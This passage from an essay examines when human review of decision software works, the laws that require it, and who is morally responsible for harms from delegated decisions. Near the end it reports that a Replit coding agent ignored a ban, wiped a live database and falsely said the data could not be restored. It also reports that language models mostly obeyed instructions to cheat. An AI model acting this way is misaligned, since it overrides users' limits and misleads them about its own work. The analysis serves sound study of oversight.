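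This is close to the moderate version of the case for waiting, with human performance as the level a system has to pass. But the argument works only if the software is nearly perfect, since otherwise someone still has to watch it, and software can be much better than humans without being nearly perfect. One of the philosophers' own examples is a program that predicted the rulings of the US Supreme Court. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a group of legal experts, which still left it wrong in a quarter of cases. A comparison of averages would also miss the claimants with two paydays.

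The proposal does suggest a good test, though. Before relying on a reviewer, an agency can ask whether it would accept the software's error rate for each kind of claim if there were no review.

### Do people and machines decide better together?

People often assume that a human and a machine will make up for each other's faults. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) checked this by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together.

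Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of spread), with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as oversight rules usually require.

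The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. One group of researchers got both results with the same experimental design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
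| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That would be a problem for human oversight, because agencies usually adopt software on the grounds that it outperforms their staff.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis, and found the same pattern. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and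 the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Some of the loss may come from how researchers design the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most of the studies gave participants no chance to learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Studies that gave participants a chance to learn tended to have better combined results, though the evidence is tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when participants also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. A plausible reason is that people can't tell whether a convincing explanation is a good one until they find out who was right.

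All these figures are averages, and an agency may want a reviewer mainly to catch rare, severe failures. Suppose a reviewer checks the benefit software, which gets all 100 two-payday claims wrong and every other claim right. She corrects 40 of the mistakes but wrongly overturns 50 correct decisions, so the total rises from 100 mistakes to 110. By the measure used in these studies, she has made things worse. But a claimant with two paydays now has a 40% chance of a correct decision instead of none. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can't detect this benefit.

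### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes in real work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

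For some time the software misread certain records, often as zero, and displayed scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had done up to December 2017.

Workers often spotted scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The county then offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

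They were much worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the software wrongly marked a report for mandatory investigation, workers investigated it 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that label. They hardly corrected overestimates below the highest scores. So while the study is encouraging about underestimates, it is fairly discouraging about overestimates, which can lead to unnecessary investigations that seriously intrude on families.

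De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for the success. Workers heard the call themselves, and they had the access and time to look up the original records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the software arrived. The study couldn't separate these causes, and workers hired after the software arrived may do less well.

The fault was also unusually easy to catch. If the software counted no earlier reports about a family that had three, a worker could open the file and see them. She would have had more trouble finding a flaw in how the model weighed those reports. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so the workers' judgment rarely conflicted sharply with the displayed score.

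In a more recent study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A wrong score would therefore do most of its harm when it is very high or very low.

### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

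Green cites the Allegheny study as an exception to a large body of evidence that people oversee algorithms badly. Police in London, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Judges who overrule bail software often make the opposite mistake of trusting it too little.

Green's second argument is that oversight rules, though they sound cautious, can do harm by leading governments to use software they would otherwise reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when they sentenced people. The court knew that critics had found errors and bias in the program, so it required a written warning about these concerns and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, partly because the trial judge would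 have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

An agency can use the same reasoning in public. It can promote its software as more accurate than its staff, then answer criticism by saying the staff check everything. When something goes wrong, it can blame the employee who signed off on the decision.

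This argument is convincing about untested oversight, but it doesn't show that a faulty program does less harm without a reviewer. Nor does Green want agencies to let the software run without reviewers. Before an agency uses the software, he would require it to explain in public why the software suits the decision and to show by experiment that people can catch the software's mistakes, first with members of the public and then with its own staff. An elected body or a public consultation would also have to approve the plan. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police.

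His proposal would require both the reviewer and the software to pass a test, which moves oversight from the mildest version of waiting to something close to the moderate one. Like other tests, though, the experiments would cover only the errors that someone thought to include.

### The allegations about nH Predict

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth alleges that reviewers had little freedom to disagree with an algorithm. The algorithm, nH Predict, was built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with records of about six million others. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. The suit alleges that the algorithm then determined he needed no more. His family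 paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

According to the newsletter, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a prediction of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could not have added a day without missing it. If it applied to the average, they could have lengthened one patient's stay only by shortening another's. On this account, staff took part in the decisions but had almost no power to change them, even when they saw clearly that a prediction was wrong.

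No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge let the lawsuit go ahead on the claim that the company had broken its contracts with patients. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to hand over information about how the tool was built and whether it was designed to replace doctors.

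The "90% error rate" often quoted from the suit is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed. As in Michigan, the people who appealed were probably not typical, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the other denials were wrong.

### When review works

Taken together, this evidence suggests some conditions that an agency can arrange before it relies on a reviewer:

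1. She can see evidence that the software may have missed or misread, such as the payslips behind a wage total.
2. She knows how to decide a case without the software, and regularly does so to keep in practice.
3. She has enough time to do this for the cases she reviews.
4. She learns how her decisions turned out, for example on appeal.
5. Her employer doesn't punish her for disagreeing with the software or set a target for how often she agrees.
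6. Someone measures how many of the software's mistakes she catches.

Green notes that people can do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. Otherwise the suggestion may influence which facts they look for.

For the last condition, an agency can plant decisions it knows are wrong and remove them before they reach a claimant. If a reviewer catches only 30 of 100 planted errors, the agency knows that she often signs files without checking them properly. Seeing errors more often also gives her a reason to stay alert.

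Meeting these conditions takes a lot of staff time. If caseworkers spend three minutes on each of 10,000 claims a month, the work takes 500 hours. At 20 minutes each, which may be what a real check requires, it takes more than 3,300 hours, and the agency loses much of the saving it bought the software for. It has enough staff time to review only some of the claims properly, so it has to choose which ones.

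### Staged release with a stopping rule

Another compromise is to start small and expand only if the results are good. The benefit agency could give the software 500 of its 10,000 monthly claims and have a caseworker properly recheck every refusal. The agency also needs to decide beforehand when to stop. For example, it could switch the software off for any type of claim in which at least four of the first 20 refusals prove wrong.

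This rule has about a 0.3% chance of raising a false alarm if 3% of refusals of one type are wrong, and about a 0.1% chance of missing the problem if half are wrong. Of the 500 claims, about five a month have two paydays. The software refuses all of them, so the fourth refusal would probably trigger the rule within the first month, and the caseworker could reverse those refusals before anyone lost her home.

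The rule works only if pay cycle is one of the types the agency checks. The agency could improve its chances of including the right type by sorting the refusals in many more ways, but this also makes false alarms more likely. With 50 separate types, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 12%. That risk is probably acceptable, since after a false alarm the agency can simply send those claims to caseworkers while it investigates.

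Officials should write the rule for stopping before they see any results, because otherwise they can find reasons to continue. Michigan kept its fraud program running while losing most of the appeals that reached a judge. It also helps if someone outside the project can enforce the rule. AI developers mostly set their own rules. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of their most advanced models, but most such measures remain voluntary.

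Conditions can also change after a successful trial. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes that banks score a job from 0 to 1 on four risks, including the loss of staff knowledge and the difficulty of recovering from a failure. If any score is 0.70 or more, a person stays involved. The bank also projects the scores into the future and uses them to set a date for reconsidering the decision. In one example, the risk from future regulation starts at 0.62 and rises by 0.05 a year. It would pass 0.70 after about 19 months, but the bank's date for reconsidering is three years away because the scores are projected only for one, three and five years ahead. The procedure is more useful as a reminder to set a date than as a way to calculate one, because the researchers chose the scores' weights by agreement within their own laboratory and tried the procedure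 only on simplified examples.

A staged release is the mildest version of waiting, since it caps the harm at each stage. It becomes the moderate version if the agency may expand the release only after the software passes a predetermined test. After a major software update, the agency should go back to an earlier stage.

### Limiting what the software may decide

An agency can also restrict the software to cases or tasks that it handles well, much as Waymo's cars drive only in certain areas. This is the mildest form of waiting, but someone still has to show that the software is good enough for the work it is allowed to do.

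Some evidence suggests that dividing the work between people and AI helps. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave each a separate part of the task from the start. In those three, people and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.22, but three experiments are too few to rule out luck. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues again found that combinations did better when people and AI divided the work. They warn that these experiments may also differ from the others in other ways.

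The division of work that protects people best lets software grant requests but leaves every refusal to a person. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after accidents no matter who was at fault, designed its claims software this way in 2018. The corporation received about two million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. The software checks that a claim is complete, looks for a familiar type of accident, and uses 12 million past claims to estimate whether the corporation should accept it. It approves simple claims at once, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, and sends the rest to staff.

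Under this arrangement, a critical weakness can delay someone's claim but can't make the software refuse it. A caseworker would have time to read the payslips of the woman with two paydays. Suppose 4% of two million claims, or 80,000, deserve refusal, and the software correctly accepts 1.8 million and leaves 200,000 to the staff. The staff would then refuse 40% of the claims they see instead of 4%, so they would no longer have to watch for something rare. But they might start to treat a claim as suspicious merely because the software passed it on, which would be automation bias even though the screen shows no recommendation.

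The method has other limits. The software's mistakes lead to wrongful payments, and fraudsters can exploit them, so the agency still has to audit some approvals. A long queue can also harm someone whose rent is due as much as a refusal would.

This middle course also works poorly when there isn't enough money for everyone. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) describes a system that ranks households for humanitarian aid, under the rule that it "may not reject anyone on its own". The system builds a queue, and a person can veto its choices or change the weight of each criterion. But Nowak reports that humanitarian appeals received only 12 billion of the 47.4 billion dollars they requested in 2025. If money runs out a quarter of the way down the queue, the people below that point get nothing because of their rank, although nobody rejected them. Nowak trained the system on an invented population and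 compared its scores with data from four real household surveys, but has not yet trained it on real aid decisions.

Finally, one of the two answers has to do fairly little harm when it is wrong, as with paying a modest benefit by mistake. Bail decisions don't meet this condition, because a wrongful release may lead to a crime and a wrongful detention may lead to someone losing a job.

### What the law requires before use

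The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the moderate version of waiting. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Before selling a system for one of these uses, a developer must identify the foreseeable risks, test the system against measures chosen in advance, and make it appropriately accurate and robust, including against attackers. The developer must also design the system so that a person overseeing it can understand its limits, ignore its output and stop it. Under the Act, that person should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues point out that the Act requires checks before a system goes on sale and afterwards.

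The Act does not define what level is "appropriate", and it lets most developers of systems on the list assess their own compliance. A supervisor who is aware of automation bias may still be swayed by it, but the Act does not require the kind of experiment Green wants to show that the supervisor can catch errors.

These duties also don't apply yet, so agencies and companies can keep using such systems without meeting them. In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

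An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Green warned that an organisation could avoid this by adding a person who signs whatever the software produces. In December 2023 the EU's highest court made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates people's credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank decided about the loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

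Article 22 is closer to Weizenbaum's view that some tasks should stay with people than to waiting, because a decision it forbids does not become lawful when the software improves. In practice it works most like the mildest version, since it often lets people ask a human to reverse a decision but doesn't require anyone to look for weaknesses first.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in April 2025 that also resembles the moderate version. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for government decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the systems. But an agency can waive these requirements for a particular system,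 and small pilot projects can be exempt. The guidance doesn't bind the states, so it would not have covered Michigan's fraud program.

California's 2026 law against firing workers by AI alone is closer to the mildest version, because it requires a person to take part in the decision. It raises the same problem as the word "solely" in European law. If a manager can comply by approving a list the software produced, the law gives workers very little protection.

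Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is trying several of these compromises at once. Under its WISeR programme, which began in six states in January 2026, private companies use AI to help check certain treatments, such as some nerve implants and skin substitutes, before Medicare pays for them. A clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. These limits put the programme close to the mildest version of waiting.

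The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves on the care they turn down, which works against that protection. The clinician can protect patients only if her employer leaves her free to approve expensive treatment. A small number of appeals would not show that the refusals were right. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed only about 12% of those refusals, but the plans reversed more than 80% of those appealed.

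## Who is morally responsible when a person delegates an action to a machine?

People usually blame someone for a harm only if she had control over what she did and knew, or was in a position to know, what she was doing. The philosopher Trystan Goetze explains both conditions in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge. Neither deserves blame unless she was careless earlier, for example by skipping the car's inspection.

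A learning system can weaken both conditions at once. Suppose a company gets more applications for warehouse jobs than its recruiters can read. The hiring manager installs an AI agent that rejects weak applicants by itself and adjusts its ratings based on how new employees do. She switches it on even though the developer has told her that it hasn't finished testing the agent on this kind of job. In the first few months, several new employees with gaps in their work history happen to quit. The agent then starts rejecting applicants with such gaps, including a well-qualified woman who had spent two years caring for her father.

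Nobody wrote that rule, and everyone involved lacked some control and some knowledge:

| | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Chose to switch the agent on, but not whom it rejected | Knew that testing was unfinished, but not that the agent would reject people with gaps |
| Developer | Designed how the agent learns, but not what it learned at this company | Knew that it might pick up chance patterns, but not this one |
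| Company's owner | Approved the purchase | Knew little about how the agent worked |

Dividing responsibility among many people can also be hard, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates this with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had made mistakes too. Several people were responsible, though nobody could say exactly how much each contributed. People who believe in a responsibility gap make a different claim, that even a perfect investigation would sometimes find nobody to blame.

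### Matthias and the learning elevator

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied the term to machines that learn. With an ordinary machine, he argues, the operating manual gives the user control by describing what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If it burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. His argument about learning machines goes roughly like this:

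1. It is unjust to hold someone responsible for what a machine does unless she has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, and if it uses a neural network, nobody can read those rules. Neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. It learns by trial and error, so it will make some mistakes even if everyone has done their job properly.
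4. People will not give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.
5. There will therefore be more and more harms for which nobody can fairly answer.

One of his examples is an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will approach the shortest possible, but it could not have predicted this wait.

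The second premise applies less well to many of today's systems than to the elevator. Developers mostly finish training a language model before they release it, so testers can examine the version that customers use, though they can still miss problems.

A bigger problem with the first premise is that it leaves unclear what a person needs to control. Nobody controlled that particular wait, but the manufacturer chose to sell an elevator that would sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual did not properly describe the dangers, but he calls this "a different point". It may be the main point for the rejected applicant, because although the manager could not have foreseen her particular rejection, she can still ask why an agent was rejecting anybody before its tests were finished.

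Matthias now focuses more on who has power. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Sparrow and the surrendering soldiers

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) uses the responsibility gap to argue against autonomous weapons as a class. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its software may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The bombing would be a war crime if a human pilot had done it, so Sparrow asks whom a court could fairly try.

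The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. More importantly, Sparrow says, an autonomous system can by definition make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

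The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, including the autonomous weapons of 2007. But he thinks holding the officer responsible becomes unfair as weapons start to choose their own targets, because the officer would then be answering for decisions he did not control.

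The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something morally responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. If a machine could suffer in a way that mattered morally, losing it would be as bad as losing a soldier, so there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

Sparrow's last premise, taken from just war theory, is that an army owes its enemies at least enough respect that someone can answer for their deaths. If nobody can, the army should not use the weapon. The only alternative he sees is to blame the officer anyway, which would be unfair.

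He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control but are too young to bear the blame themselves. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same comparison to argue the opposite. If a child soldier kills civilians, most people would hold the officer who recruited him responsible, because the officer started something he knew he couldn't control. This reading seems more natural, but it doesn't settle the matter, because recruiting a child is wrong even if he never fires a shot. We may blame the officer for recruiting the child rather than for losing control, and using an autonomous system, unlike recruiting a child, isn't always wrong in itself.

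Other philosophers have looked for a solution within the army. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already provides a way to allocate responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. In the hiring case, the company's owner could promise to answer for every rejection. That would give applicants someone to complain to and probably make the owner more careful. But a promise to answer for a harm doesn't make someone guilty of it, just as paying for a window his child broke doesn't make a father guilty of breaking it.

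### Answering for the choice to delegate

The Cambridge chapter argues against Matthias and Sparrow that a person can be responsible without having control at the time of the harm. Suppose a man who knows he has epilepsy drives anyway, has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car by then, but he knew the risk and chose to take it. In the same way, someone who uses an autonomous car or weapon can't predict each accident but can foresee what kinds may happen. If she doesn't know about them, she should have found out. The chapter accepts that there may be a gap in responsibility if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

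Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, addresses those harder cases, starting with drunk driving. A very drunk driver may neither control the car nor know what she is doing when she hits a child, but she is responsible because she earlier decided to drink and drive. Porter argues that delegating to a machine works similarly, since delegation by definition involves losing direct control.

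According to Porter, when a person delegates an action to a machine, the machine takes her place and acts with her authority, so the results count as if she had acted herself. Merely starting something would not be enough to make her responsible for everything that follows. Someone who organises a cricket match, for example, isn't normally responsible if the ball knocks out a fielder.

Porter applies this to people at three levels: the user who hands over the task, the regulators who approve the system, and the developers who set its limits. In the hiring case, neither the manager nor the developer can escape responsibility by pointing to the other. If no regulator approved the agent, only the user and developer levels apply.

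Porter then separates being open to moral judgement from deserving blame. Everyone who took part in the decision to delegate has to justify it, but some may succeed. Participants deserve blame if they were negligent, if the purpose did not justify the risk, or if they considered only how likely and severe a harm was, without asking, for example, whether the people at risk would benefit.

This separation is sensible, but the framework can't guarantee that someone will be to blame. If the manager, the developer and the regulator all had good reasons and took proper care, and the agent still wronged somebody, Porter's framework would require all three to explain themselves and might then excuse them all. That is not necessarily a failure, because most people accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. But the framework closes the responsibility gap by ensuring that someone must answer for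 a harm, which is less than Sparrow wanted.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, argue that the user is responsible. In their view, only someone who can respect other people's rights and be punished for violating them has a right to act freely in society. A machine doesn't meet these conditions, so it acts only by borrowing the user's right, and the user is responsible for how the machine uses it. By this argument, the manager has been responsible for every rejection since she switched the agent on.

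They hope this will also make machines safer indirectly, since customers who are held responsible for what a product does will want a reliable one. But users often know the least about a system's faults. If the developer had known that the agent penalised career gaps but had said nothing, it would be strange to blame the manager alone. Porter's three levels deal with that case better.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also criticise the idea that a low error rate makes the remaining harms mere accidents. An employee who does wrong less often than her colleagues is still responsible when she does wrong. This is a useful correction to the human-fallibility reply, because people harmed through the use of a machine may still be owed an explanation even if it makes fewer errors than people do on average. But the comparison works better for misconduct than for honest mistakes. We don't usually blame a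 careful recruiter for misjudging an applicant, even if the applicant suffers.

### What if the manager knew that the tests were unfinished?

The hiring manager did not know about the rule on career gaps, but she knew that nobody had finished looking for such problems. Whether that makes her responsible depends on how much she has to foresee.

If the developer had told her that the agent tended to reject people with career gaps, she would have no excuse for those rejections. But if the agent had leaked applicants' addresses to a stalker through a flaw that no expert had imagined, most of us would hesitate to blame her. The actual case is between these two, because she could foresee that the agent would reject some people for bad reasons, but not which people or what reasons.

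Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that merely knowing about a risk doesn't make someone responsible for what happens. A tourist who knows she might be mugged on holiday isn't at fault if it happens. That is true, but the tourist is risking her own safety and the mugger makes a separate choice to harm her, whereas the manager is imposing a risk on other people and no one else decides to harm them.

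A doctor giving a vaccine may know that one patient in a million will react badly. If it happens, we don't blame her for giving the injection, even though she foresaw that kind of harm, because she had a good reason to accept the risk and no safer way to get the same benefit.

In fact, anyone who makes enough decisions can foresee some harm. If the agent wrongly rejected only one in 1,000 qualified applicants, and 2,000 of them applied, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection would be

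1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

A manager who relied on human recruiters could also be almost certain that they would make mistakes. So foreseeing some harm doesn't by itself make a manager reckless.

How much blame she deserves depends on what she could have done to reduce the risk. She could have run the agent for two months without letting it reject anyone and compared its choices with the recruiters'. This would have taken little effort and might well have revealed the problem. She could also have had it sort applications but left the rejections to people. She deserves blame because she had easy ways to reduce the risk and used none of them. If the agent had been far better than the recruiters, and further testing would have taken years, she would deserve much less blame, even knowing what she did.

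Deploying a system with known but unfixed weaknesses partly closes the responsibility gap, because somebody has knowingly chosen the risk and must justify it. Whether that person is to blame depends on how much harm waiting would have prevented and how much it would have caused.

What we blame her for also matters. Suppose another manager installs the same unfinished agent, but none of her new employees quits and the agent never learns the rule. Both managers made the same choice with the same information. If we blame people for the risks they take, both are equally to blame, even though only the first owes an applicant an apology.

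If knowledge makes people responsible, a manager might be tempted not to find out about a system's weaknesses. The Cambridge chapter argues that ignorance doesn't excuse people who had a duty to know, just as it doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule. A company that skips tests to avoid learning of weaknesses is therefore no less responsible than one that tests and ignores the results.

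Sparrow's point about warnings also needs a limit, because a developer that says only that its agent "may make mistakes" gives the manager no information she can use. Here, the developer said it had not finished testing the agent on warehouse jobs. That gave her a reason to wait, and so passed much of the responsibility to her. The developer still keeps some, since it could have held back that version until the tests were done.

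### A subordinate who can refuse

If the manager had told a human recruiter to reject everyone with a career gap, the recruiter could have asked why, objected or refused. A recruiter who obeyed would have shared the blame, but a machine that does the same thing shares none. Goetze's article in the Blog of the APA shows a 1979 IBM slide with the conclusion that a computer "must never make a management decision" because nobody can hold it accountable.

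This doesn't mean that using a machine makes the manager more guilty. Blame isn't a fixed amount to be shared out, so a manager who gives a human recruiter a wrongful order can be fully to blame even though the recruiter is also to blame. But when she replaces the recruiter with a machine, she loses someone who might have stopped her.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured how much this might matter. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned as many US cents as the numbers they reported. Someone who always reported a six would earn 60 cents, compared with 35 cents on average for an honest person. One group reported the rolls themselves, and three others delegated the reporting to a machine in different ways. There were 597 participants in all:

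| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people let them choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were very similar.

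Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how openly people had to ask for dishonesty. To cheat with explicit rules, participants had to tell the machine, for example, to report a six when the die showed a two. With the dial, they only had to favour profit. The 15% may exaggerate the difference, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from full accuracy counted as at least partly cheating. The sums were also tiny. Still, the hiring manager may face the same temptation. Even if she would never write "reject anyone over 50", she might tell an agent to find "people who will stay for 20 years".

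In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. When instructed to cheat, about half of the human agents refused to do so fully, despite a financial incentive to obey, while the language models almost always complied.

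The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer versions have since replaced them all and may refuse more often. Adding warnings to the instructions reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it. The most effective warnings were strongly worded bans on cheating in the specific task, so someone has to anticipate the misconduct and write a new ban for each task.

People also use other people to avoid doing wrong themselves. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, participants who could choose someone to divide money on their behalf tended to choose those who gave the least away. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes that study, but in its own experiment, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative. That experiment used a game in which a group has to contribute enough money to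 avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation therefore seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on whether people have to commit in advance.

A machine may also do something it was told not to do. In 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit and told it not to touch his live data. Medsker and Virmani (2026) report in *The accountability vacuum* that it still wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. If a human assistant had ignored such an instruction, the assistant would have borne most of the blame. Here only Lemkin and Replit could be blamed, Lemkin for giving the agent access and Replit for building a product in which an agent could override the user's ban. Replit's chief executive announced changes, including automatic separation of test data from live data,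 which were more useful than punishing the agent would have been.

### Would it matter if nobody were to blame?

Some philosophers think that a responsibility gap would do little harm. The Cambridge chapter says that we hold people responsible partly to prevent the same wrong from happening again, and partly to show that the victim's dignity matters. It argues that we can do both without a culprit. A programmer can correct an algorithm that ignores women's applications without anyone being punished, and a funeral honours a dead soldier whether or not someone is responsible for his death.

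This underestimates how often somebody needs a reason to make the correction, and blame is one of the few things that make an institution look for its own mistakes. The woman with the career gap probably doesn't know why the agent rejected her, and the company loses little by not finding out. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government kept relying on a faulty calculation for about three years after the fault became public knowledge.

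Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke summarise two related views. Tigard denies that the gap exists, because our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Königs doubts that we can tell when a gap occurs, or why it would matter morally. Both have a point about the hiring case, where it wasn't hard to find someone who had to answer for what happened. If the company gave the woman an interview, apologised and retrained the agent, she might not care much whether anyone was also guilty. But these remedies happen only if somebody has a duty to provide them.

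Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also mention Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who in 2021 argued that there are several responsibility gaps, not one. Their four gaps would need quite different remedies in the hiring case:

| Gap | In the hiring case | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody can fairly take the blame for the rejection | Decide before launch who approves the risk |
| Moral accountability | The manager can't explain the decision to the applicant | Use a system whose reasons staff can check |
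| Public accountability | Outsiders can't find out how the company selects people | Publish audits of the rejections |
| Active responsibility | Nobody regards it as their job to prevent such mistakes | Give a named employee the task and the time for it |

Considering each responsibility gap separately is more useful than asking whether a single gap exists, because a company can close one and leave the others open. For example, finding a manager who is to blame would not tell the applicant why the agent rejected her.

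John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, has argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody. If two patients need the last ventilator, a doctor who has to choose may carry guilt for years although she did nothing wrong, and letting a machine choose could spare her that. The argument doesn't help the hiring manager, because she had a good alternative. Institutions may also describe ordinary failures as tragic choices. An agency that hired too few caseworkers could say that it had to let software decide which claimants would go without help.

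Goetze proposes that people sometimes have a duty to take responsibility even when they aren't to blame. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, we expect the parents to apologise, explain, and try to put things right, even though they didn't break it and couldn't have predicted that it would happen. He thinks developers and users have a similar connection to the systems they put into use. The manager and the developer should explain the rejection, apologise, and look for similar ones. If they can't explain how the agent decides, they should replace it. This covers cases where nobody was careless, and so nobody is to blame under Porter's framework.

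### Blaming the nearest human

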